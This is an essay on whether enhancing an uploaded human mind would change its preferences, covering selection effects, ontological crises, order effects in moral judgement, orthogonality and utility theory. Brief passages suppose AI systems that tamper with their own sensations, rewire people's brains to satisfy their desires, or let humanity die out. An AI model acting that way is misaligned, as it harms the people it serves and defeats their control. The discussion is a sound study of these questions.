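Engineers who don't understand a brain could still improve it by trial and error. They could make a thousand copies of an upload, alter each one slightly at random, give them all the same tests and keep the one that did best. Then they could do the same with copies of the winner. Human intelligence evolved in roughly this way.

But random changes will affect more than test scores. Suppose that the copies' scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and that the same is true of some feature of their values, such as how ambitious they are. Suppose also that the correlation between score and ambition is 0.2, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The best of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean (a standard deviation is a measure of spread, and about two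 thirds of the copies would lie within one of the average). In this model, a copy's expected ambition, also in standard deviations, is its score multiplied by the correlation:

0.2 × 3.24 ≈ 0.65.

A winner with that level of ambition would be more ambitious than about 74 per cent of the copies, although the engineers only wanted a cleverer upload.

Making fewer copies would help less than one might expect. The best of 100 copies would be about 2.5 standard deviations above average in test score and 0.5 above in ambition, while the best of a million would be about 4.9 above in score and nearly 1 in ambition. However many copies the engineers make, each standard deviation gained in test score would come with a fifth of a standard deviation more ambition.

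The figure of 0.65 is an average. The winner will also differ from the other copies in ways unrelated to its score, and with a correlation as low as 0.2 these differences are larger, with a standard deviation of about 0.98. They may go either way in later rounds, as in Nesov's random walk, but the shift from selection will continue in the same direction for as long as the correlation lasts.

How worrying this is depends partly on how much the copies differ. The standard deviations describe the spread among altered copies of one upload, which may be much smaller than the spread among humans. If the alterations were tiny, a shift of 0.65 standard deviations in ambition might be too small to notice. But the gain in intelligence would be tiny too, so engineers who wanted a large gain would need larger alterations or many rounds.

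Test scores and values could be correlated because they depend on the same circuits, as in the cases above. The tests could also create a correlation, because a copy may score higher if it cares more about doing well and practises on evenings when the other copies would rather talk to their families. Engineers who kept that copy would be selecting directly for a change in values.

Among humans, correlations between cognitive ability and patience are often about as large as the one in the example. Dohmen and colleagues gave a representative sample of 1,012 adults in Germany two short tests, one of matching symbols to digits and one of naming as many animals as possible in 90 seconds. About half the participants then chose between €100 at once and larger sums in a year's time, and each had a one-in-seven chance of being paid according to one of their choices. The correlation between ability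 and impatience was −0.124. People one standard deviation higher in ability were willing to wait for a rate of return about 15 per cent lower. The link remained after the researchers accounted for differences in education, income and access to money, but they leave open whether ability causes patience.

Burks, Carpenter and colleagues (2009), in *Cognitive skills affect economic preferences, strategic behavior, and job attachment*, found similar correlations among 1,066 trainee truck drivers in the United States. They distinguished between how patient people are when choosing between today and a later date, and how patient they are when choosing between two future dates. Scores on a non-verbal IQ test had correlations of 0.139 with the first kind of patience and 0.126 with the second. If intelligent people were more patient only because they controlled their impulses better, the correlation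 with the first kind should be clearly stronger, since impulses mainly concern what one can have now.

The truck drivers also played a game that comes closer to what people usually mean by values. One player could send $5 to another, who could then send up to $5 back, and the experimenters doubled whatever either of them sent. Drivers with higher IQ scores returned more to partners who had sent them money and less to partners who had sent nothing. If a similar pattern held among altered copies, selecting the most intelligent might produce an upload that was more generous to people who had treated it well and less generous to people who hadn't.

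The link between intelligence and patience has replicated well. In *Delay discounting and intelligence*, Shamosh and Gray (2008) combined 24 studies and found an average correlation of −0.23 between intelligence and the discounting of delayed rewards, although more than half of the studies were of children. The review *Individual Differences in Intertemporal Choice* describes later large studies with correlations between about 0.17 and 0.31 in size.

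The evidence that more intelligent people are less risk-averse is much weaker than it looked in 2009. Dohmen and colleagues gave the other half of their sample twenty choices between a sure payment and a gamble with an even chance of €300 or nothing. The sure payment rose from zero to €190 over the twenty choices. More able participants required larger sure payments to give up the gamble, and the correlation between ability and risk aversion was −0.233. Burks and colleagues found a correlation of −0.158 among their truck drivers. But *Cognitive ability and risk aversion* (Lilleholt, 2019) combined 97 studies with 90,723 participants and found a correlation of just −0.07 for gambles in which people could only win, and no relationship for gambles that involved losses.

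Even the small correlation that remains may have little to do with attitudes to risk. Someone who wants the most money on average will choose the gamble in the first fifteen of the twenty German choices. Someone who chooses at random will take it in about ten, so they will look cautious. If less able people make more mistakes, they will seem to dislike risk more than they do. Andersson, Holm and colleagues tested this idea on members of the Danish public in *Risk Aversion Relates to Cognitive Ability*. They could produce a negative or a positive correlation between ability and risk aversion by changing the set of choices so that random answers looked either cautious or bold.

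Mechera-Ostrovsky, Heinke and colleagues (2022), in *Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences*, combined 30 studies with 18,422 participants and estimated the overall correlation between cognitive ability and risk aversion at −0.03, with a 95 per cent credible interval from −0.08 to 0.02. The average correlation was −0.10 in tasks where random answers look cautious and close to zero in the others. According to Dohmen, Falk and colleagues (2018), in *On the Relationship between Cognitive Ability and Risk Preference*, more able people tend to be less averse to risk when the situation is to their advantage. *From financial scarcity to risk and time preferences* reports, with what it calls modest statistical evidence, that people who were better at planning were more risk averse.

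An upgrade that only reduced an upload's mistakes could look in tests like a change in what it wanted. Mistakes may also explain part of the link between intelligence and patience, since the more intelligent truck drivers were more consistent in both kinds of choice. Burks and colleagues think mistakes are only part of the explanation. They propose that people dislike options whose value they can't see clearly, and that less able people have more trouble seeing the value of a delayed or uncertain payment. If so, an upgrade could make an upload more patient by helping it see the value of future payments more clearly, and its underlying preferences might stay the same.

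Studies of inherited differences between people give some idea of what genetic selection would do. *Genome-wide association study of delay discounting identifies 11 loci* cites twin studies in which genes accounted for 35 to 62 per cent of the variation in discounting. *Genetic Propensity for Delay Discounting and Educational Attainment in Adults* reports that genetic scores for how far adults go in education are also associated with discounting in children of nine or ten. Selecting embryos for educational success would therefore probably also change how patient the resulting people were, even if nobody intended it.

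Altered copies of an upload might not follow the human pattern, because the engineers' random changes, unlike human genes, would not have been filtered by natural selection. Most random changes to a working brain would do harm, and some would probably harm many functions at once. The copies with the lowest intelligence scores might then also have the most disturbed values, so keeping only the highest scorers would remove some of them. This would stop helping once scores rose above the original's, because the engineers would then be selecting for improvements and not just for an absence of damage. They could also select for unchanged values, but only as far as they knew how to measure values.

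### Filling gaps with whatever works

Emulating the parts of the brain that nobody understands would also involve trial and error. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024) compares brain emulation with other ways of making people much more intelligent, including editing the genes of adults or embryos, transplanting neurons, and using electrodes to connect distant parts of one brain or the brains of two people. Benson-Tilsen favours work on embryos and considers value drift much more likely with emulation than with the alternatives. The other methods modify a working human brain or the natural process that grows one, while emulation has to build the whole brain in software.

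One of his reasons concerns the structures beneath the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. These deeper structures play a large role in hunger, fear, sexual desire and attachment to other people, and they are more varied than the cortex. A good model of one patch of cortex may work fairly well for many others, but scientists would have to study each of the many deeper structures separately. So a project could have an accurate model of the parts that do most of the reasoning but still have a poor model of the parts most involved in wanting.

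His other reason is that engineers will fill in the missing details by seeing what works. Suppose nobody knows how a certain group of cells in the hypothalamus adjusts its activity over several days. The engineers try different settings until the upload is calm, attentive and good at its job. Many settings might pass this test, including some under which the upload slowly stops missing its friends. Ordinary human development settles such details in a child, but the engineers' idea of good performance would settle them in the upload. Engineers can measure whether an upload solves problems far more easily than whether it loves the same people in the same way.

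Some of these errors would take a long time to show. Benson-Tilsen notes that scientists know something about what happens inside a neuron in under a second, but much less about processes that take longer than about five seconds, and he thinks the slow ones are necessary for the kind of thinking we care about. An upload with the wrong slow processes might seem normal during an afternoon's conversation with its family but become a noticeably different person over the following months. The 2025 survey by Zanichelli and colleagues found that most current brain models leave out neuromodulators such as dopamine, which makes the results of the dopamine studies more worrying.

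Nesov's argument allows for a perfect copy, but many upgrades would create new gaps even in that copy. If engineers added a hundred million neurons to an upload's prefrontal cortex, they would have nothing in the person's brain to copy the new connections from. They would have to train the connections, which would require some measure of success. They could train the new neurons to leave the upload's existing choices unchanged, but this would give no guidance on choices the original had never been able to consider.

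Benson-Tilsen gives reasons for his ranking of the methods but no measurements, and he says the numbers in his summary table are made up. The difference between methods also depends partly on which ones are compared. Editing an embryo's genes creates a new person, who has no earlier preferences to lose, so drift in the sense used here can't occur, though the parents may still find that their child wants things they don't. Editing the brain cells of an adult is a closer comparison. Benson-Tilsen thinks this could raise intelligence by two or three standard deviations at most, and the limit on the gain may also limit the damage. An upload has no skull to restrict its size, so engineers could go much further.

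As Benson-Tilsen points out, engineers could repeat an emulation's computation exactly and test one small change at a time. They could give the original and upgraded versions the same experiences and compare every neuron, which nobody can do with an adult who has had gene therapy. The engineers would still need to know which differences mattered.

### What evolution left undone

Algernon's law, an argument from evolution, also gives a more general reason to expect a gain in intelligence to have a disadvantage. The name comes from a story by Daniel Keyes in which a laboratory mouse called Algernon becomes brilliant after an operation and then declines. As Benson-Tilsen states the law, if human evolution could have made some change to the brain and didn't, the change is either neutral or harmful to reproductive success. If intelligence, other things being equal, helped our ancestors to have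 descendants, then a change that raises it must either have some disadvantage or be one that evolution couldn't have made.

The disadvantage can't be identified from the law alone. It could be a greater need for food or a head too large for an easy birth, but it could also be a change in motives. Someone so absorbed in geometry that they lost interest in sex and forgot to feed their children might be extremely clever and leave few descendants. The law gives engineers reason to expect some disadvantage, but they have to find out for themselves whether the upload would use more electricity or become less affectionate.

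Benson-Tilsen lists six ways round the law, and they carry different risks for an upload's preferences. The safest are probably those that use resources our ancestors lacked or accept costs that no longer matter. The human brain consumes about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, which was a serious burden when food was scarce and would be a minor expense for a computing centre. If energy was the only thing that stopped evolution from making some improvement, there is no particular reason to expect a cost in motives as well. (The engineers might still cause one by training the new parts badly.)

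Two other exceptions concern selection. Engineers could select more strongly than nature did, for example to remove slightly harmful mutations that natural selection never eliminated. This would be closer to repair than to redesign, but it could still select for values by accident. Evolution may also have begun to select against higher intelligence at some point. Engineers would want to know why before reversing this. If very clever people had fewer children because they cared less about having them, then increasing the same kind of intelligence might also increase that indifference.

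Engineers might also find better brain designs than evolution did. Algernon's law doesn't apply to a design that evolution never produced, but for the same reason nobody has seen what a person with such a brain is like.

The last exception is that people's values differ from what evolution selects for. Few people try to have as many descendants as possible, and they might accept fewer in return for more intelligence. But evolution also gave humans much of what they care about most, including love for their children and loyalty to friends. A change that made people cleverer by weakening these attachments could have left our ancestors with fewer descendants, and most parents wouldn't want it either. An engineer who finds an easy way to make an upload more intelligent should therefore ask why humans don't already have it. It would be reassuring to learn that the change would have used too much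 energy. If nobody can explain why humans lack it, the change may take away something the upload would not have agreed to give up.

Some gains in intelligence have no known drawback. Growing up without lead in their blood makes children more intelligent on average, and nobody thinks it makes them worse people. It probably also makes them less impulsive, so what they want may change a little, but for the better by almost anyone's standards. Benson-Tilsen supports getting rid of lead poisoning but doesn't expect it to do much to raise humanity's highest levels of intelligence. He considers existing drugs, brain training and better sleep far too weak for that as well. No treatment has yet made a healthy adult dramatically more intelligent, so nobody has been able to check whether such a person still wants the same things.

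## How better understanding alone can change preferences

Even an upgrade that went exactly as planned could change what an upload wants. Suppose the engineers don't damage any of its attachments or accidentally select for anything, and the only change is that the upload understands the world better and reasons more accurately. It may find that some things it cared about don't exist in the form it had supposed. It may face questions on which it never had a preference, or notice that some of its preferences contradict one another and that it has to give one up.

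### When the world turns out to contain different things

An ontology is the set of things and properties a mind uses to describe the world. Most people's ontologies include chairs, promises, other people and pain, and people use these terms to say what they want. Someone who learns that the world works differently may have to replace some of the terms and then work out what their old wishes mean in the new ones. Peter de Blanc (2011) called this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. His example is a machine that models the world with classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature. It calculates the temperature from the movement of atoms. If its makers replace its physics with quantum mechanics, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and the new model may not include them at all. The machine then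 has a better model of the world but can no longer tell what would achieve its goal.

The machine's makers could avoid this by giving it a goal about its own sensations, which stay the same whatever theory it holds. De Blanc rejects this because the makers care about the world, and a machine that cared only about its sensations might tamper with them. Such a goal wouldn't suit an upload either, since a mother who wants her child to be safe would refuse a device that only made the child look safe.

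De Blanc's own proposal is to translate the goal. He represents it as a utility function, which gives each possible state of the world a number, with higher numbers for better states. To translate it, one needs a map from each state in the new model to its counterpart in the old one. A new state then gets the utility of its old counterpart. If it has several possible counterparts, the map gives each a probability and the agent takes the average:

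utility of a new state = sum over old states of (probability that the old state is its counterpart × utility of the old state).

Choosing the map is the difficult part. De Blanc wants it to depend only on how the two models work, not on how their states are named, and to match the states exactly if the models have the same structure. So he adds a second map, from the old model back to the new one, and tests the two together. The first map translates a state in the new model into the old model, the old model predicts what some action would do, and the second map translates that prediction back. The result should be as close as possible to the new model's direct prediction. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should also predict the same observations. A computer program searches for the pair of maps with the smallest total disagreement.

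De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can step left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It wants to be at the right end, so that place has a utility of 1 and the others 0. Then it discovers that the corridor has five places. The table gives the best map from ten runs of the program and the resulting utilities, with a second goal added for comparison.

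| Place in the new corridor | Counterpart in the old corridor | Utility if the goal was the right end | Utility if the goal was the third place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

With the original goal, the agent goes to the right end of the longer corridor, as most people would expect. The second goal is harder to translate. In the old corridor, the third place from the left was also next to the right end, so the agent never had to decide which it wanted. In the new corridor these are different places, and the map sends the agent to the fourth place, next to the right end, and gives the third about half as much utility. This would suit an agent that had wanted to be near the right end, but not one that had wanted to be exactly two steps from the left. The map can't reflect the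 agent's reasons because it depends only on the structure of the models.

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large ontologies. The method also assumes that the agent's senses and possible actions stay the same, and it doesn't handle models that divide time into steps of different lengths. An upload that had new senses and ran a thousand times faster than before would need a more general method.

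*Ontological Crisis in Humans* (2012), by LessWrong contributor Wei Dai, extends the idea to people. It describes a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house. The robot's model of the world contains everyday objects, and its goals refer to coins. A prankster replaces the model with one based on modern particle physics. The part of the program that scored coins now receives information about particles, and the robot crashes.

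Dai thinks human preferences refer to everyday objects in much the same way. People's working models of the world treat the self, other people and "dumb matter" as basic kinds of thing. In these models, pain is a sort of label attached to a person, and someone can be selfish just by treating whatever is labelled "self" differently from everything else. Physics has no such labels, so a mind that described the world entirely in terms of particles would need a detailed account of which particles it was made of before it could be selfish.

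A commenter on Dai's post objected that learning that apples are made of atoms had never made it hard to eat them. Dai's explanation is that people don't really replace their ontology. They keep the old one and consult physics when it is useful, so a doctor can prescribe a painkiller without deciding which patterns of particles constitute pain. This works well while borderline cases are rare, but people already disagree about which animals can feel pain and when a fetus can.

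Uploads would make borderline cases common. Dai doubts that the usual patchwork could cope with people who have huge numbers of copies or merge into group minds. Another commenter asked what someone who believes in giving everyone's views equal weight should do when one person can copy themselves a thousand times. An upload might face such questions on its first day, and a more intelligent one might be less willing to leave them unanswered.

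Dai suggests that there may be no translation principled enough to satisfy a careful mind, which would then find nothing worth wanting. A reader replied that the problem was more likely to be too many translations than too few, since a great many would fit a person's preferences in every familiar case. In the corridor, for example, two places match the old third place equally well. The reader's diagnosis seems more plausible for most human concerns, because people who learn some physics seldom stop caring about everything.

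Another commenter on the same post thought that everyday preferences already refer to the physical world. A person's brain turns the world into a picture of people and objects and then judges the picture, so the two steps together amount to a rule for judging the world. For an upload, this would mean keeping the original's way of seeing things and consulting it after each upgrade. That would preserve the original's judgements along with its mistakes, and would give no reliable answer about a group mind that the original could see only as a confusing crowd.

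LessWrong's reference page *Ontological crisis* gives loss of faith in God as a clear human example. Dai considers it a mild one at most, since the former believer's world still contains the same people and objects. But one of Dai's readers pointed out that losing faith could still change someone's behavior a great deal. A believer who always put pleasing God first might hardly ever have needed their other preferences to make a decision. After losing their faith, they have to rely entirely on those preferences, which they may never have thought about carefully.

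### Questions nobody has had to answer

Some preferences may not exist until a person needs them. Lukas Gloor, in *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, calls someone's values under-defined if there is no uniquely correct way to say what they value, even given everything there is to know about them. He thinks people discover some of their values but have to create others. Nesov compared preference to source code. If that is right, there is an answer for every situation, including ones the person has never considered, and arguments only help the person work it out. The answer could exist even if nobody knew it, just as a program's code settles whether the program will ever stop running, though no general method can tell us which programs stop.

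Gloor imagines a comfortable retreat where a person can reflect for as long as they like, with help from an AI adviser and simulated copies of themselves. They could find out, for instance, what they would value if they had read the moral philosophers Derek Parfit and Peter Singer after LessWrong instead of before. If every copy ended up with the same values, it would be natural to say that the person had discovered values they already had. If the copies disagreed, either the person's values were under-defined or something was wrong with how they had reflected.

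Gloor mentions one way the order of arguments could matter. Each time a person's views settle into a consistent whole, they may become more attached to the principles that hold it together. Suppose an upload wonders whether it is worse for a thousand identical copies to suffer than for one. It is convinced by an argument that identical experiences are a single experience occurring in many places, and adopts the principle that identical minds count once. When someone later asks it to imagine each copy begging for help, it regards its sympathy for the extra copies as a natural mistake. If it had imagined the begging first, it might have decided that every copy counts and seen the argument about identical experiences as a clever excuse. It could reach either view from the same arguments without an error of logic, and even ten arguments can be heard in more than 3.6 million orders.

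*Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* describes effects of this kind as widespread in research on moral decisions. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, tested whether expertise protects against them. They asked 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects to judge pairs of cases about a runaway boxcar that will kill five people. In one case, someone can flip a switch to divert it onto a track where it will kill one person. In another, someone can stop it by pushing a hiker into its path. The share who gave the two actions the same moral rating was 24 per cent among those who read the switch case first and 45 per cent among those who read the pushing case first. When the hiker fell through a trapdoor instead of being pushed, the figures were 46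 and 70 per cent.

The philosophers were about as susceptible as everyone else. Among philosophy professors who specialised in ethics, the share who rated a pair equally went from 26 to 56 per cent depending on the order of the cases, but there were only 99 of these professors, so the apparently larger effect may be due to chance. The researchers also asked half of all participants to reflect on each case and consider variants of it, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long, but the order affected them just as much.

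This is still a long way from full information and unlimited reflection, and general principles may be more stable than judgements about cases. In 2012 the same researchers had found that 62 per cent of philosophers accepted the doctrine of double effect after seeing cases in one order, but only 46 per cent did after seeing them in another. The doctrine holds that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing them as a side effect. In the later study the figures were 59 and 62 per cent, too small a difference to be meaningful. *Let’s not get ahead of ourselves*, a paper on moral reasoning and moral progress, also mentions research suggesting that people treat the first case as evidence about the second and change their minds more readily in one direction than in the other. If so, longer reflection might remove some of the effect. But most of the philosophers already knew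 the kinds of case they were judging, while an upload asking how much a half-merged copy of itself matters would have no familiar cases to go by.

Many philosophers recommend aiming for reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts their judgements about cases and their general principles until the two fit together. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) modelled a community whose members do this. Every member was guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, but getting the community to converge on a small number of equilibria was surprisingly difficult. The model suggests that two careful thinkers can both reach equilibrium and still disagree, though copies of one upload might agree more often because they would start with the same views.

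### Which contradictory judgement to give up

People also have preferences that contradict each other, and a more intelligent upload would notice more of these contradictions. Suppose an upload is deciding how to spend the next ten years. It prefers being near its family to composing music, because the music can wait. It prefers composing to volunteering at a hospital, because it has a talent for music. And it prefers volunteering to being near its family, because the patients need it more than its family does. Each preference seems reasonable, but together they form a circle. If the upload were willing to pay a little for each switch, someone could charge it to move from family to volunteering, then to music, and then back to family, so that it ended up with its original plan and less money.

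To get a consistent ranking, the upload has to reverse at least one of the three judgements. It can reverse any of them:

| Judgement it reverses | Resulting ranking |
|---|---|
| Volunteering over family | Family, music, volunteering |
| Family over music | Music, volunteering, family |
| Music over volunteering | Volunteering, family, music |

Each option comes first in one ranking and last in another. The other three possible orders would each require reversing two judgements. So even if the upload changes as little as possible, logic doesn't determine how it should spend the ten years.

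The upload could give up whichever judgement it holds least firmly, but the judgements rest on three different considerations (timing, talent and need) that it has never had to weigh all together. The upgrade might affect how it weighs them. If the upload can now imagine the patients' lives more vividly, it may give their need more weight than before, although it has learned nothing new about them.

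The order in which the upload compares the options could also determine which one it ranks first. If it decides that it prefers family to music and then music to volunteering, it will conclude that family comes before volunteering and may never compare those two directly. If it starts by preferring music to volunteering and then volunteering to family, it will put music first. An upload could instead leave the circle of preferences unresolved and pick something, as people often do. That would be harder for a superintelligence making decisions for millions of people, because others could exploit its inconsistency or suffer from it.

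### Whether intelligence favours particular goals

Order and chance would matter less if more intelligent minds tended towards particular goals. Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that they needn't. His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning something a mind wants for its own sake. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A mind could use these skills to cure diseases or to count the grains of sand on a beach. He allows some exceptions. For example, a very simple mind might be unable to hold a very complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that strongly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

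The thesis allows that some goals are unreasonable. Bostrom borrows Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future suffering except when it will happen on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational, but Bostrom argues that the man could still be extremely good at planning. Even if there are moral facts that motivate anyone who fully grasps them, a mind might plan brilliantly but lack the ability to grasp them.

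If Bostrom's thesis is right, a superintelligence could have exactly the same goals as the original upload. But one with slightly different goals could be just as intelligent, so its intelligence wouldn't lead it back to the original goals. The thesis is about which minds are possible, and doesn't cover how to turn one into another. Bostrom says that an emulation might keep some of a person's motives after being enhanced, but that the enhancement could easily corrupt them.

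An upload would usually have reason to protect its own goals, but Bostrom describes exceptions. An agent might change a goal so that others can trust it to keep a bargain, or because it wants to become more compassionate. It might also discard part of its goals if they take up more storage than they are likely to be worth. He adds that humans often seem happy to let their values drift, perhaps because they don't know precisely what those values are. An upload with the same uncertainty wouldn't know what to protect.

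Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, contrasts the view that a perfectly rational being could have any values at all, which he associates with David Hume, with the view that some values are more rational than others and a fully rational being would also be fully moral, which he associates with Immanuel Kant. If Kant was right and greater intelligence makes minds more rational, a rapid growth in intelligence would bring what Chalmers calls a morality explosion. He points out that greater intelligence might not make minds more rational, or that Kant's kind of rationality might already include morality, so that intelligence alone wouldn't produce that kind of rationality. He leans towards Hume's view but isn't certain.

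On the Kantian view, some changes in what an upload wants would be improvements. An upload that cared only about people from its own country might come to see, as it understood more, that this was indefensible. Uploads might reach the same values whatever order they encountered the arguments in. But correct values might not be the ones humans want a superintelligence to have. Chalmers writes that morality could favour either enhancing humans or creating an objectively better species, although human self-interest favours enhancement. If morality favoured the better species, a perfectly moral upload might let humanity die out, and the original person might have done anything to prevent this.

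There is little evidence that better reasoning brings better values. The philosophers Kumar and Campbell argue that people make moral progress partly by noticing that they treat similar cases differently and correcting this. *Let's not get ahead of ourselves* objects that none of the studies they cite investigates whether such reasoning changes moral beliefs. The ethicists in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's study had practised this kind of reasoning for years, yet the order of the cases still affected their judgments. Kant's claim was about fully rational beings, so this doesn't refute it, but it gives engineers little reason to rely on it. Even if they were sure he was right, they would still have to work out whether a change in an uploaded mind's preferences came from insight or damage.

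### Which of these changes are drift

Whether a change of this kind is drift depends on what the original's exact preference had already settled. If the agent in the corridor had gone to the left end after finding a fifth place, it would have drifted, because both models contain a left end and it never wanted to be there. An upload would drift in the same way if it stopped caring about pain because pain doesn't appear in physics. One of Dai's commenters distinguished things that aren't fundamental from things that aren't real. Pain is real even if it consists of something else, so a concern about pain can survive the translation. If someone lived to please a god who doesn't exist, nothing in the new ontology corresponds to what they wanted. Some of their later preferences will be new, but these need not be drift if their exact preference was always for what they would want once they knew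 the truth.

Forming a preference where the original had none isn't drift either, since there was nothing to change. But it could lead two copies of an upload to want completely different futures. If the original's exact preference left just twenty independent yes-or-no questions open, there would be more than a million ways to complete it, all consistent with everything the original wanted. The original might still object to how the copies settled those questions. It might have wanted to think them through, and would be dismayed to learn that the order of a reading list had decided them, especially if someone else had chosen the order to get a particular result.

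Circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, are the hardest to classify, because any repair overrides a judgement that the original really made. If the original would have given up the same judgement after enough thought, the repair isn't drift. If it would always have given up a different one, the upload has the wrong ranking, and if the upload now holds that ranking as its considered standard, it has drifted. If the original might have given up any of the three judgements, depending on how its thinking went, its exact preference didn't include a ranking and none of the repairs is drift. Engineers could try to find out which case applies by giving copies of the original plenty of time to think, but each copy would have to consider the options in some order, and that order could affect which judgement it gives up.

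## What a theory of preference would have to supply

Whether an upload has drifted depends on what the original's exact preference was, and nobody has a method for finding that out. A theory of preference is supposed to provide one. Nesov did not set out in his comment what such a theory would contain, but what engineers would use it for suggests four requirements:

1. Given a physical description of a mind, it must say what the mind prefers.
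2. It must separate the preference from the mistakes the mind makes in acting on it.
3. It must say whether two minds have the same preference, even if they are built differently.
4. It must still give answers in situations unlike any the mind has met.

An upload's engineers would have a complete physical description of it from the start, but nothing in that description would be labelled as a want. Neuroscience can supply a few labels. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012), which is not about uploads, describes research in which pleasure is a "gloss" that certain small regions of the brain add to sensations. Engineers could find these regions in an upload and check that they were as active after an upgrade as before. But this test would not detect a change in what the upload enjoys, for example from its daughter's company to sorting spreadsheets, if it enjoyed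 both equally.

Separating preferences from mistakes is hard even in principle. A man who keeps forgetting his planned Sunday visits to his father may have a strong wish to see him and a poor memory. In another discussion on LessWrong, one participant said that people's whims are all anyone can observe, and doubted that there was a single right way to make them consistent. Another distinguished the answer a person gives about their preferences from the correct answer, and said that people recognise some of their own answers as errors. The first asked how anyone could tell the two apart, and whether a market also has an ideal price that actual trading only obscures. The second didn't claim to have a method for telling correct answers from mistaken ones.

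It may be easier to tell whether two preferences are the same than to work out what either one is. For example, if engineers replaced part of an upload with a faster part that provably gave the same output for every input, they would preserve the upload's preference without learning what it was. However, the upload would only reach the same conclusions sooner. To make it more intelligent in any other way, engineers have to change some of the outputs, and then they need to know which changes affect what it wants.

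### Holding constant what nobody understands

Nesov thought that people have only an intuitive notion of preference, and that nobody can hold such a thing constant while changing the mind it belongs to. Temperature was once an intuitive notion too. Before thermometers, someone could keep a bath at a steady temperature by feel, but not if their hand had just been in ice water, which makes lukewarm water feel hot. Thermometers let people measure temperature without relying on touch, and physicists later extended the concept to places nobody can touch, such as the inside of a star. An upload that asks itself after an upgrade whether it still wants the same things has the same problem as the bather with the cold hand, because the upgrade may have altered the judgement it is using to check.

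Nesov's claim is too strong if taken literally. Bakers kept sourdough cultures going for many generations before anyone knew what yeast was, and parents pass on a grammar they couldn't state. They do it by copying and by not changing anything the result might depend on. Engineers could do the same with an upload, since a backup preserves its preference perfectly without any theory. The difficulty comes when they want to make large changes to a mind but keep one aspect of it the same, much as a baker who moves to a warmer kitchen and a different flour can't just repeat the old routine and has to go by taste.

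So the claim holds only for changes that affect whatever a preference depends on. Andreas's more cautious version of the argument still holds, because without a theory nobody can tell which changes those are.

Nesov was looking for a theory himself. Elsewhere on LessWrong he described an approach he called syntactic preference, which treats a person as a formal program and defines the person's preference in terms of that program. Part of its appeal was that the definition never referred to things in the world, such as people or atoms, so an ontological crisis couldn't undermine it. The approach would also suit uploads, which are already programs. But he said his ideas about how to extract a preference from a program were too vague to share usefully, and that he wasn't confident the approach would lead anywhere.

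Another participant asked why people couldn't just write their preferences down. Nesov answered that preferences contain too much detail, and that the description would use an ontology that might turn out to be wrong. The participant then imagined someone who has all the usual human values but would gladly give up the rest to fill the universe with pleasure, and suggested that a one-line goal would be good enough for this person, and perhaps for everyone. Nesov asked how anybody would know that a simplified goal was good enough, since he thought people would need something much like the theory to find that out.

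### Preferences as utility functions

Economists have long had an exact definition of what it is for two agents to have the same preference. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave it in the 1940s, in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. They considered an agent that chooses between lotteries, each of which offers various outcomes with various probabilities. They assumed that its choices meet four conditions:

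- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good to it as B.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a given chance of A to the same chance of B, when whatever happens otherwise is the same in both cases.

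Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences between lotteries satisfy certain axioms, one can give every outcome a number, its utility, such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher average utility. To find these numbers for an upload, one could give 0 to the worst outcome, say a life of idleness, and 1 to the best, say a life of composing music. If the upload is indifferent between a life of teaching and a lottery with a 70 per cent chance of composing and a 30 per cent chance of idleness, teaching has a utility of 0.7.

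The numbers are fixed except for the choice of zero point and unit, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. So two agents have the same preferences over a set of outcomes exactly when their utilities are related by

u₂ = a·u₁ + b, with a greater than 0.

It makes no difference what the agents are made of or how intelligent they are. If uploads met the four conditions, and the original and upgraded versions described outcomes in the same terms, engineers could use this formula to compare the two versions.

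People don't meet the conditions. Apart from having circular preferences, many of them violate independence in a way that Maurice Allais pointed out in 1953. Offered a choice between a million dollars for certain and a lottery with a 10 per cent chance of five million, an 89 per cent chance of one million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing, they take the certain million. Offered a choice between an 11 per cent chance of one million and a 10 per cent chance of five million, they go for the five million. If nothing has a utility of 0, the first choice implies that

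u(1 million) > 0.10 × u(5 million) + 0.89 × u(1 million), and so 0.11 × u(1 million) > 0.10 × u(5 million).

The second choice implies that

0.10 × u(5 million) > 0.11 × u(1 million).

No utility function can represent two preferences that are inconsistent with each other. Muehlhauser and Helm point out that a machine told to satisfy people's desires couldn't satisfy incoherent ones, and might come closer to its goal by rewiring their brains.

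An upgrade might do some of this rewiring by accident. Suppose an upload makes the usual pair of choices before an upgrade, and afterwards takes the million both times. Its preferences about these lotteries are now consistent, but it may have either stopped making a mistake or lost a real preference for certainty. People disagree about which pairs of choices are rational, and Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found in 1974 that some changed their minds when the experimenters argued for one answer. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory can't settle which of these happened to the upload, because it assumes that an agent's choices are already consistent and treats whatever the agent chooses as what it prefers.

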